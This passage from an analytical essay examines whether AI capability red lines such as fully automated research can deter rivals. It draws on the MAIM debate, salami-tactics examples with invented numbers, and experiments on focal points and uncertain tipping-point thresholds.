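The argument so far assumes that the defender sees every step correctly. Intelligence about a foreign laboratory would be much less reliable, and the small changes that salami tactics involve are the hardest to detect. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) illustrates the problem with a warning system that triggers an automatic military response. To catch a scattered attack with no obvious concentration of missiles and bombers, the system must be so sensitive that innocent events such as a falling satellite will sometimes set it off.

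False alarms can change the result of the earlier example with equal steps. Suppose the rival takes its ten steps in ten different months over ten years. The defender's intelligence service detects every step but also raises a false alarm in one of every 20 quiet months. That makes five or six false alarms over the decade, so about 65% of its alarms are real. With q at 0.2, responding to a real first step prevents a loss of 28, which is more than the 20 the defender loses by responding. But because some alarms are false, responding to an alarm prevents a loss of only about 18 on average, so the defender does better to wait.

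If the response is sabotage, the loss from a false alarm could be far greater than 20, because the defender would have attacked a country that had done nothing. Slantchev concludes that sound judgement generally requires human intervention. But the rival knows that an official who can cancel a mistaken response can also cancel a justified one.

The defender can partly overcome the noise by comparing measurements taken further apart in time. A change too gradual to notice from month to month may be obvious over five years.

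### Why people overlook small changes

Unlike the defender in these examples, people often let a step pass without weighing the costs. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a study of how one legal change leads to another, asks readers to imagine a proposed ban on .50-caliber rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban would greatly affect crime or gun rights. Most people wouldn't care, because they prefer to spend their limited time on larger questions. They may defer to politicians or organisations they usually trust. Journalists also lose interest, because the sixth or seventh step in a series is barely newsworthy.

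Volokh adds that people who strongly resist a minor change risk looking extreme or petty, so moderate people give way to those who care more. An intelligence officer might feel this pressure when reporting that a foreign laboratory now lets AI agents choose 60% of its experiments, up from 55% last year. The increase is only five percentage points, and the officer's superiors have many other matters to deal with.

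Small steps can add up to a large change without anyone planning it. Volokh describes judges who faithfully apply a vague rule and decide that it should reach slightly further than in earlier cases. Other judges defer to that decision because it is close to the precedents, and the next case starts from there. The law can end up at a position that no court would have adopted in one step. Inspectors deciding whether people still direct AI research could do the same. They might accept one human approval a day because that is close to approving every experiment, and later one a week because that is close to one a day.

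Small changes can also make a larger one look moderate. In an experiment that Volokh cites, half the participants chose a mid-range camera over a cheaper one. When the experimenters offered another group the same two cameras plus an expensive one, 72% chose the mid-range model. Once governments accept AI systems that choose their own experiments, a system that sets a laboratory's research plan for the month may seem like a compromise between current practice and full automation.

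Small steps don't always attract less resistance. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, The Volokh Conspiracy's reprint of this part of the article, Volokh notes that voters who oppose every tax increase might put up more total resistance to ten increases of two percentage points than to one of 20. He claims only that small steps meet less opposition in some situations. Intelligence services also differ from ordinary voters because governments pay them to notice small changes, but the politicians who read their reports are as short of time as everyone else.

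### Ways to counter small steps

The most direct remedy is a response that harms the defender less. Maass considers threats to retaliate with war a weak defence, since the defender seldom wants to carry them out over a minor interest. He recommends a range of smaller punishments, fast detection, and defences that make a slice hard to take. If responding in the equal-step example meant a loss of 8 instead of 20, even a defender that considered only the current step would respond immediately. That assumes the response works. If it stopped the rival only half the time, it would prevent an average loss of 5, which is less than the 8 lost by responding.

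A defender can also leave the next dangerous move to its rival. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States imposed a naval quarantine on Cuba instead of bombing the Soviet missile sites. As Slantchev explains, the Soviet Union then had to decide whether to run the blockade and risk a fight. Stopping deliveries of advanced chips to a country would have some of the same effect, because that country would have to find a way around the restriction or escalate. The restriction would have less effect on a country that already had enough chips.

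**Tripwires.** A tripwire is something a rival can't pass without setting off a response. Slantchev's example is the American force in Western Europe during the Cold War. It was too small to defeat the Soviet army, but the Soviets would have had to attack it in strength to advance, which would have left no doubt about their intentions. The United States was also very unlikely to accept the deaths of tens of thousands of its soldiers without fighting back.

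Foreign inspectors in large data centres could do part of this job for an AI ceiling. A government that wanted to start openly forbidden research would have to expel them, and nobody could dismiss that as a small change. But Slack, in a dissertation on tripwires, argues that a tripwire backed by reinforcements can prevent a conventional war while leaving an attacker free to try less effective methods short of war. Similarly, inspectors might prevent a sudden breakout but fail to stop a laboratory from gradually giving its AI agents more independence.

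The defender can compare each new situation with a fixed starting point and announce that it will respond once the total change passes a certain size. Suppose that in the doubling version it responds to the first step that would bring its total loss above 10. It acts at the seventh step, having lost about 6, while a defender that considers only the current step waits until the ninth and loses 25.

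This rule works on creep as well, because the total rises whatever the rival intended. But the defender loses only about 6 from the seventh step itself and would lose 20 by responding, so a response will again look excessive. The defender has to care enough about its reputation or its future losses to accept that loss. The rival could also stop just under the limit and keep its gains. The rule also needs a quantity that both sides can add up. They could add up chips, but they have no agreed unit for the independence of an AI researcher.

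**Threats that leave something to chance.** Some responses are too destructive for anyone to carry out deliberately over a small loss. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead, for example by moving forces so close together that fighting might start by accident. Suppose each side would lose 500 in a war. No sensible defender would start one to save 10, but it might accept a 3% chance of one, which is an average loss of 15.

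If the defender created the same risk at each of ten steps, the chance of war would reach about 26%. The rival's expected loss from war would then be 131, which is more than the prize is worth if the rival also values it at 100. A rival that made this calculation would not begin. If it began anyway, the defender would face the same 26% chance of war and could also lose the prize.

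## The dispute over whether an AI limit must be precise

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) say it can't reliably deter anyone, because no government could say exactly which AI project would provoke an attack. Its defenders reply that governments have often deterred each other without drawing an exact line. The disagreement matters here because a rival using salami tactics advances in small steps that take advantage of whatever a limit leaves unclear.

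### How MAIM is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments will disable a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the system, other governments may be at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The paper also argues that a country expecting sabotage will hesitate to start such a project. A project is at risk as soon as any capable rival believes that it poses an unacceptable danger.

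The paper arranges the possible attacks on a ladder, with espionage at the bottom. Covert sabotage is next, such as getting an insider to tamper with training data, followed by open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres are higher still, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI are at the top.

The paper's clearest trigger is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. In its example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A foreign government that could see inside the laboratory would easily recognise such a project at full scale.

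### No obvious moment to respond

In his MIRI critique of MAIM, David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the defender must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four concern whether the defender can and will carry out its threat, whether the threat outweighs what the rival stands to gain, and whether the rival considers what it could gain and lose.

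Abecassis thinks a line at fully automated research is about as late as a line could be. A laboratory might need very little time to turn permitted software development into a decisive weapon, so the defender would have almost no margin for error. He also expects the speed-up that AI gives researchers to "increase smoothly over time", so a rival could approach full automation in small steps, and the defender would struggle to justify responding to any one of them.

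In response to the point about timing, Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Even if they are right, the defender still has to decide when the recursion began. If people's share of the work falls a little each month, the defender could have a year to respond and still not know which month to count as the start.

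Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, raises a similar objection in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney imagines the United States slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs, so that China never sees a jump that would prompt it to intervene. China would find these steps easier to detect than a change in who chooses the experiments, because data centres are large and use a lot of power. But Chinese officials could detect each step and still not know which one went too far.

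### Moving the line back

Abecassis doubts that it would help for a government to draw the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible. A model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a limit on research ability would affect much ordinary development. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training, by refining it or giving it software tools that let it work more independently. A foreign government would have to use spies to keep track of all these changes.

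He proposes moving the line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Governments could monitor these more easily, but a line there would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two of his MIRI colleagues, suggests lengthening breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories. It leaves open which activities could serve as a red line.

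Computing power can also grow by small steps, as in Delaney's example. Two governments could at least agree on a number of chips and check it, but they might draw the wrong conclusion from it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a case in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Governments could also miss progress that needs few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with its R1 model, which it had developed for much less than leading American models cost.

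Inspections would reduce both kinds of mistake, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis calls this circular because a government can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. He sees one way out, which is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in. He considers this close to blackmail and apparently without precedent.

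Hendrycks and Khoja's account suggests a less drastic solution. They expect deterrence to begin with ordinary spying, and they describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". A government might therefore learn enough to make its first threats believable without inspections. That would be harder if laboratories improved their security, which they have good reason to do because criminals and terrorists could also steal their models.

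### The case for a vague line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance. They define deterrence as influencing a rival's behaviour by shaping how it perceives risk. A precise line is one way to do this, but governments can also talk to each other continually or use strategic ambiguity, which means deliberately leaving a rival unsure what would trigger a response.

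Those who argue that an AI limit need not be precise point to cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no country has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Delaney adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew its incursions would go unpunished.

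In both examples, however, the two sides can recognise the event itself. A border is precise, so a Russian pilot can know whether he has crossed it and is unsure only about the response. A national blackout is also hard to miss. Similarly, the United States leaves China unsure whether it would fight for Taiwan, but Abecassis notes that the implied red line is a large-scale attack. With automated AI research, a laboratory's own managers might not know whether they had crossed the line.

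Cyber deterrence also offers little guidance on small steps. Delaney notes in passing that countries already treat cyberattacks as normal, so the American threat may prevent a catastrophic attack while leaving rivals free to carry out lesser ones. This matters more for AI, because a hundred minor advances in research automation could add up to full automation, while a hundred minor intrusions into a power grid don't add up to a national blackout. A laboratory may also profit from each increase in automation, whereas a country would gain little from taking down a rival's grid in peacetime.

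Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and agree that threatening sabotage over "AGI" wouldn't effectively shape a rival's expectations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but companies and researchers define it in many ways. Fully autonomous research is a clearer limit. Both camps therefore agree that a limit needs some precision, but disagree about whether this one is precise enough.

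A government can also be precise in private and vague in public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends this for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI. Officials would have a detailed, largely classified policy, and the public version would be shorter and "deliberately less specific". Officials would not have to invent a policy during a crisis, and rivals would still have to guess at the details. But the theft of a model is a distinct event that officials can plan for, whereas a private policy on automated research would still have to define what counts as automated research.

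### When uncertainty about the line deters

An example with invented numbers shows when a vague line could work better than a clear one. Suppose a rival can take ten steps, each worth 10 to it. The defender will respond to one of them, and the rival thinks each is equally likely to trigger the response. The response blocks that step and ends the advance, and the rival loses 100.

The first step has a 10% chance of provoking the response. The rival's average gain from taking it is 9 and its average loss is 10, so the rival doesn't take it. If the defender had announced that it would respond at the eighth step, the rival would have taken seven, so ambiguity is better for the defender in this case.

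If the rival loses only 45 from a response, the first step becomes worth taking. Each step without a response makes the next one riskier, because fewer possible positions for the line remain. The rival therefore stops after five steps, but by then there is a 50% chance that it has provoked a response. An announced line would have let it stop in time and avoid the conflict.

Doubts about the defender's resolve matter even more. Suppose the rival again loses 100 if the defender responds, but believes there is only a 50% chance that the defender would ever respond. The first step now has a 5% chance of provoking a response, so the rival takes it. If five steps pass without a response, the rival lowers its estimate of the chance that any line exists from one in two to one in three. The rival would take at least nine steps.

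| What the rival expects | Steps it is willing to take | Chance of provoking a response on the way |
|---|---|---|
| A response at the eighth step, announced in advance | 7 | None |
| A certain response costing 100, at an unknown step | 0 | None |
| A certain response costing 45, at an unknown step | 5 | 50% |
| A 50% chance of any response, costing 100, at an unknown step | At least 9 | At least 45% |

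Strategic ambiguity therefore works best for a defender whose threat is severe and widely believed. Threats of AI sabotage may not be believed. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. He estimates that if China expected a US superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, there is a 60% chance it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by six months. This is one analyst's judgement, but it is much closer to the even odds in the last row than to certainty.

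The example also assumes that the rival weighs the risk before each step. A company that creeps toward a limit may not do this, and a vague limit gives it even less reason to stop and check.

### Rules, standards and a missing court

Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Legal scholars call a speed limit of 60 a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, says the two differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what someone did.

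A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply. On those grounds alone, a standard seems suitable for an AI ceiling, because only a few laboratories could come close to the ceiling and it would be difficult to write a rule in advance for every way they might divide work between people and machines. Rules also tend to forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct. A ban on letting AI do more than 90% of research tasks could stop a safe project at 91% and permit a dangerous one at 89%.

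A standard is also harder to evade by staying just inside its limit. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast this with tax law, which they call particularly fragile because it doesn't use underspecified standards. They overstate this, since US tax law lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, and courts can disregard a transaction whose only purpose is to avoid tax. But these examples support their wider argument, because judges can use such standards against people who follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose.

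The comparison is weaker on who decides. A driver who thinks his speed was reasonable must still pay the fine if a court disagrees, but no court has such authority over the United States and China on AI. If American officials say that people still direct a laboratory's research and Chinese officials disagree, each government judges for itself, and China could act on its judgment with a cyberattack. Courts also explain their decisions, which tells other drivers what to expect, while an attacker may give no explanation.

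Instead of a court, Hendrycks and Khoja propose detailed, continuing dialogue in which governments would say how they would respond to specific developments. Officials could go through hypothetical laboratories one at a time, including one where a scientist approves 200 AI projects a day. After enough cases, the two governments would know fairly well what each meant by "fully autonomous". This could settle many honest disagreements before they became dangerous. It would work less well with a government that argued for whichever answer suited its own laboratories.

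### Ambiguity about what a country has

Economists have studied strategic ambiguity formally, but much of this work concerns a different kind of uncertainty from that created by a vague limit. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction. The small power can refuse inspections so that the big power doesn't know whether it has them.

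Uncertainty about whether a small power has weapons can protect it. Suppose a big power would gain 4 by attacking but also lose 10 if the small power turned out to be armed, for a net loss of 6. If inspectors report that the small power has no weapons, the big power attacks. If the big power has to guess and thinks the chance of weapons is 50%, it would lose 1 on average by attacking, so it stays away. The small power is then safe without having built weapons, which gives it less reason to build them.

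Attacking on a guess can also go wrong. If the big power puts the chance of weapons at 30%, it expects to gain 1 on average and attacks, but if its estimate is right, it will face the weapons three times in ten. Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity can reduce the spread of weapons and sometimes benefit both countries, but that it also hides information and can lead to harmful mistakes. They cite Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The United States invaded in 2003 anyway.

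The big power in this model is unsure what its opponent has, whereas the dispute over MAIM is about a country that is unsure what its opponent will tolerate. The model therefore doesn't show that a vague red line works. It applies more directly to a government that hides whether it can sabotage its rival's data centres.

Ambiguity about a country's AI could even have the opposite effect. In the model, doubt about whether the small power is armed protects it because its weapons would hurt an attacker. Under MAIM, a rival's advanced AI is the reason to attack, so a country that hid its progress might provoke sabotage of a harmless project. Baliga and Sjöström include a similar case, a leader who might share weapons with terrorists. A big power that was sure it faced such a leader would be more inclined to attack him if he was armed.

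### Sabotage as a message

Hendrycks and Khoja write that if dialogue fails, a rival can learn from early escalation that it has crossed a line. Delaney likewise thinks China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate before a war.

However, a victim that mistakes sabotage for an accident gets no message, and *Superintelligence Strategy* favours cyberattacks partly because some leave few obvious signs. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can identify the saboteur. A developer that kept losing training runs might slow down, but it couldn't tell which activity to stop. An open attack would send a clearer message but would be more likely to start a larger conflict.

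Abecassis offers some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In the exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but he had yet to see it stop AI development. Sabotage seems to have become a routine hindrance to research in these games, though he calls the sample limited, and players may behave differently from governments.

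The effect of such a message also depends on what the other side already believes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". *Superintelligence Strategy* says that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that it is currently unclear what states' red lines on AI are and how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. A government that intended only a small warning might therefore start a much larger conflict.

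### If no single step is decisive

Abecassis argues that because AI progress is smooth, governments should draw an earlier line. Mazarr, another critic of MAIM, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the US research organisation RAND. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps". If so, there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, but there is also less to fear, because no single step would let one country suddenly dominate the others.

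He expects progress to be uneven as well as gradual. AI might far exceed people in one field and help much less in biology or strategic decision-making, where events are too complex for intelligence alone to control. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make products. Many advantages would therefore take years to matter, giving a rival time to notice and adapt.

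Mazarr proposes replacing threats with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure harder to damage. This would remove the danger of sabotaging a country over creep or an honest disagreement, and it would also mean that no one was threatening to enforce a ceiling.

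Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that power will grow gradually. In the earlier example where each step harmed the defender twice as much as the one before, the last two of ten steps did three quarters of the damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with fully automated research could leap ahead even if its rival had been only months behind. Delaney takes a position between theirs and Mazarr's. He sees no exact threshold for superintelligence and thinks the gap between America and China matters instead. He thinks China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's, but notes that its smaller supply of chips could leave it behind even if it had the same models.

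Mazarr acknowledges that leaders might act on fear even if progress is gradual. He writes that neither government so far seems to expect a sudden and decisive shift, but accepts that this could change if a single profound threshold appeared.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Many AI researchers also expect gradual progress, but they disagree about red lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees included current and former employees of leading AI companies, academics, and people in other industry jobs and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then gradually becomes more independent.

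One researcher at a leading company did expect something like a threshold. The researcher thought that AI would need certain key abilities, such as judging its own answers, before it could improve itself, and that human time would then no longer limit progress. A test for such an ability might provide a sharper line than the share of work that people do. But a company could reach that point without telling anyone, and half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

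The participants were split over whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. The most basic problem, quoted earlier, was that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could pass the test without being dangerous, or fail it and be dangerous anyway. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the worry but much harder to measure. Lawyers face the same difficulty in writing a rule that covers neither too much nor too little.

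Participants also worried about enforcement. One called verification "a nightmare", and some thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried about timing, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

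Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They and others suggested making companies report how much of their AI research they had automated and giving outsiders a better view of models used only inside the company. Field and colleagues say that almost all participants favoured measures of this kind, but this doesn't show that almost all preferred them to red lines, since a participant could want both.

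These results can't show how common each opinion is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and the sample wasn't random. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author developed the categories for the analysis with no second person to check them, and Anthropic's Claude model sorted participants' views for the charts. The interviewers also defined a red line broadly, as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, so a participant who favoured one might have been thinking of a company policy rather than a threat between countries.

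Transparency would provide the regular measurements that help against creep, but a government that has threatened sabotage would still have to decide which report justifies it.

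## Experiments on focal points and uncertain thresholds

Much of the argument over AI red lines depends on how people behave when they have to agree on a limit, or avoid a danger without knowing where it begins. Economists have studied both problems in experiments with volunteers playing for money. In one kind, two players try to make the same choice without talking. In the other, a group contributes money to avoid a shared loss, and the experimenters vary how much the players know about the total needed.

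### Choosing the same building

Schelling thought that people who need to match each other look for a focal point, an answer that stands out. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who simply picked an answer, such as a number, with people who tried to pick the same answer as a partner they couldn't consult. The first group was needed because two people can match just by liking the same number. Someone picking freely might choose a favourite, while someone trying to match has a reason to choose 1, the first whole number. The results supported Schelling, although the two groups' answers differed in relatively few of the tasks.

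Both partners in these tasks wanted only to match. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested what happens when each partner also slightly prefers one meeting place. They asked University of Chicago students to imagine choosing between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. A pair would receive money only if both chose the same building.

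In one version, each student would get $100 wherever they met. In the others, one student would get more at the Sears Tower and the other more at the AT&T Building. The larger payment was $101 in one of these versions and $110 in another, and the smaller was always $100. A student would give up little by accepting the smaller payment, but both would get nothing if they failed to meet.

Students often coordinated on an obvious choice when the payments were equal. If nine students in ten choose the Sears Tower, for example, two students paired at random will make the same choice 82% of the time. Even a slight difference in payments made the obvious choice much less effective. In one two-option game, a difference of about 2% lowered the coordination rate below the 50% expected from coin tosses.

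The rate can fall below 50% because the first and second players tend to favor different buildings. If 70% of the first players choose one building and 70% of the second players choose the other, a pair meets only 42% of the time. Crawford and colleagues suggest that players look at the payments first and use a famous name only to break a tie. Some choose the building that pays them more, while others expect their partner to do the same and give way. The pair fails to meet if both insist or both give way. Later experiments with three options suggest that this explanation is overstated, although players in them also coordinated less when their interests conflicted. Isoni and colleagues found a similar weakening in bargaining experiments published in 2013 and 2014.

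### Lines that favour one side

An AI limit would almost certainly favour one country. Suppose the United States has a larger number of advanced chips than China, and the two governments want to limit computing power. They might allow each country the same number of chips, or freeze both countries at what they have now. Both rules are obvious choices, since one treats the countries equally and the other keeps the existing situation. But the first would end the United States' lead, while the second would preserve it. Each government could sincerely believe that the rule it prefers is the natural place to stop.

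Two sides may find it easier to settle on a line that leaves them about equally well off. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) gave players three possible outcomes, one of which was best for the pair as a whole. Players were more likely to reason their way to that outcome when it also divided the money more equally than the others. A total ban on fully automated research would impose the same rule on both countries, but a country about to fully automate its research would give up more than one that was years behind.

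The sums in these games were small, and governments might try harder to coordinate when their security is at stake. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) partly tested this by varying the amount of money. Larger stakes improved coordination when the players' payments were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. This result does not support the idea that rivals with conflicting interests will coordinate on the obvious line merely because the stakes are higher, although even the largest stakes tested were trivial compared with those of a war.

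The Chicago students also had to choose once, without communicating, whereas governments can negotiate for years and offer something in return for accepting an unfavourable line. The experiments therefore apply better to a tacit limit than to a negotiated one. MAIM would create a tacit limit if governments inferred each other's red lines from threats and behaviour.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

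Two rivals that agree to hold back may still not know how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied this with a threshold public-goods game, in which everyone benefits if the group's contributions reach a certain total, whoever made them. They didn't mention climate change to the players, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

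The students played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per student. In the other four, after everyone had contributed, a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold within a range centred on 150. The students knew the range and that every number in it was equally likely. Before contributing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. The whole group saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding. The students played five practice rounds with changing partners, then played once for real.

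Ten groups played each version. The results for the known threshold and the widest range came from an experiment Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012.

| Threshold in chips | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
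| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None | 18% |

The sharpest change comes between the second and third rows. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that didn't make themselves completely safe still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, the highest contribution by any group was 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold, so all ten groups were certain to lose. Only one group in the last two rows had any chance of avoiding the loss, at 7%.

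Students pledged slightly more with the widest threshold range than with a known threshold (an average of 15.8 chips, up from 14.7), but they contributed about half as much (7.7 chips, down from 15.1). In a questionnaire afterwards, students facing a known threshold or the narrowest range mostly said that their pledges signalled what they meant to give. Those facing wider ranges said they had pledged mainly to encourage others to contribute.

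### Why free riding returns

Free riding means letting others bear a cost while sharing the benefit. It doesn't pay when the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students contribute 15 chips each. A student who also contributes 15 finishes with €12.50, not counting a separate €20 for taking part. A student who contributes nothing makes the group fail and finishes with €2.75.

Now suppose the threshold is somewhere between 140 and 160, and nine of the ten students contribute 16 chips each. If the tenth does the same, the group is completely safe and that student finishes with €12. If the tenth contributes only the ten cheap chips, the total is 154 and there is a 30% chance of losing €15. Even with that risk, the student expects about €13.20, so holding back is the better choice. But if all ten students reason this way, the group contributes 100 chips, is certain to miss the threshold,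 and everyone finishes with only the €20.

The general rule comes from the effect of a single expensive chip. It costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the student who contributes it, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 20 chips, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. That saves the student an average of €0.75, which is less than the chip costs. If the range is only 10 chips wide, one more chip saves €1.50 and is worth contributing. Barrett and Dannenberg express the dividing line as

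φ = X / (c − b)

Here X is each player's loss if the group fails, c is the cost of an expensive chip, and b is what the chip returns to the person who contributes it. With a loss of €15, φ is about 15.8 chips. When the range is narrower than φ, cooperating is in each student's own interest as long as the others also cooperate. Students facing wider ranges contributed more than the zero chips the model predicts, but not enough to be safe.

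The group as a whole gains from the same chip even when the range is 20 chips wide. The chip saves ten students €0.75 each and costs the group only €0.50 after counting the return everyone receives. The students failed because each received only a tenth of the benefit of reducing the risk.

Two governments near a capability ceiling could face a similar choice. If nobody knows how much automation is dangerous, a laboratory that lets AI agents choose a few more experiments gets all of the benefit and adds only slightly to the risk. Its government might agree that both countries should stop but still prefer not to stop first.

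The formula also gives some reason for optimism about AI, because a larger loss widens the range of uncertainty in which restraint makes sense. If failure cost each student €150, φ would be about 158 chips, and full cooperation could hold even if the threshold might be anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that regard superintelligence as a threat to their survival might therefore hold back even when they are very uncertain where the danger begins. The unknown red line in the earlier example of strategic ambiguity deterred the rival for the same reason.

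### Repeated play and open records

Players cannot respond to a free rider in a game played only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people at the University of Western Australia played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 per round. After every round, the group saw what each member had given. If the group's total contributions were too low at the end, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money.

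In an experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, ten groups knew that they needed to contribute $120, and another ten knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240. The first set contributed $119 on average and the second $101.40. In the first set, 90% of groups reached $120, compared with 30% in the second. An earlier experiment with the same two versions produced similar averages, €121.20 and €101.40, so the effect doesn't appear to be a fluke.

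Perfect monitoring therefore didn't solve the problem. Groups with an uncertain threshold contributed less as the game went on, even though everyone could see the decline. Members could punish one another only by contributing less themselves, which made the loss more likely. Similarly, inspectors in AI laboratories might give two governments an accurate record of a worsening situation without giving either a reason to stop.

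Halfway through the game, the experimenters unexpectedly gave two further sets of groups a narrower range for the threshold. Among groups told it lay between $84 and $156, 40% reached $120, hardly more than the 30% that did so without any warning. Among those told it lay between $108 and $132, 70% did. Contributions in the second half of the game were clearly higher after the more precise warning, but with only ten groups in each set, the difference between 70% and 30% could have arisen by chance.

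A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this with 750 online participants in groups of five. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They contributed much more in the second half, but only 28% of the groups given the wider new range and 36% of those given the narrower one reached 150. Among groups that had expected a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start, 28% reached 150.

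The groups had limited time to make up for low early contributions. A group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had given 55 by the halfway point needed 95 of those 100 to reach 150. Better tests of AI systems could likewise come too late if countries had already built most of what they needed for automated research.

In this experiment, knowing the threshold also wasn't always enough for groups to reach it. All the groups that knew they needed 100 tokens, half of what they had, reached that threshold. When the known threshold was 150, three quarters of what they had, only 64% did. Uncertainty had a weaker effect at the lower level, where 80% of groups facing a range of 50 to 150 still contributed at least 100. A precise AI limit could therefore fail because keeping to it requires too great a sacrifice.

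### Talking, voting and intermediate targets

Communication helps some groups. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three members of each group contribute the maximum for three rounds, while the other three gave nothing and so ended up richer. When the players took over, the richer members still gave much less. Groups that could exchange non-binding pledges were far more successful, because the richer members could signal that they would make up the difference. However, the players in that experiment knew the threshold.

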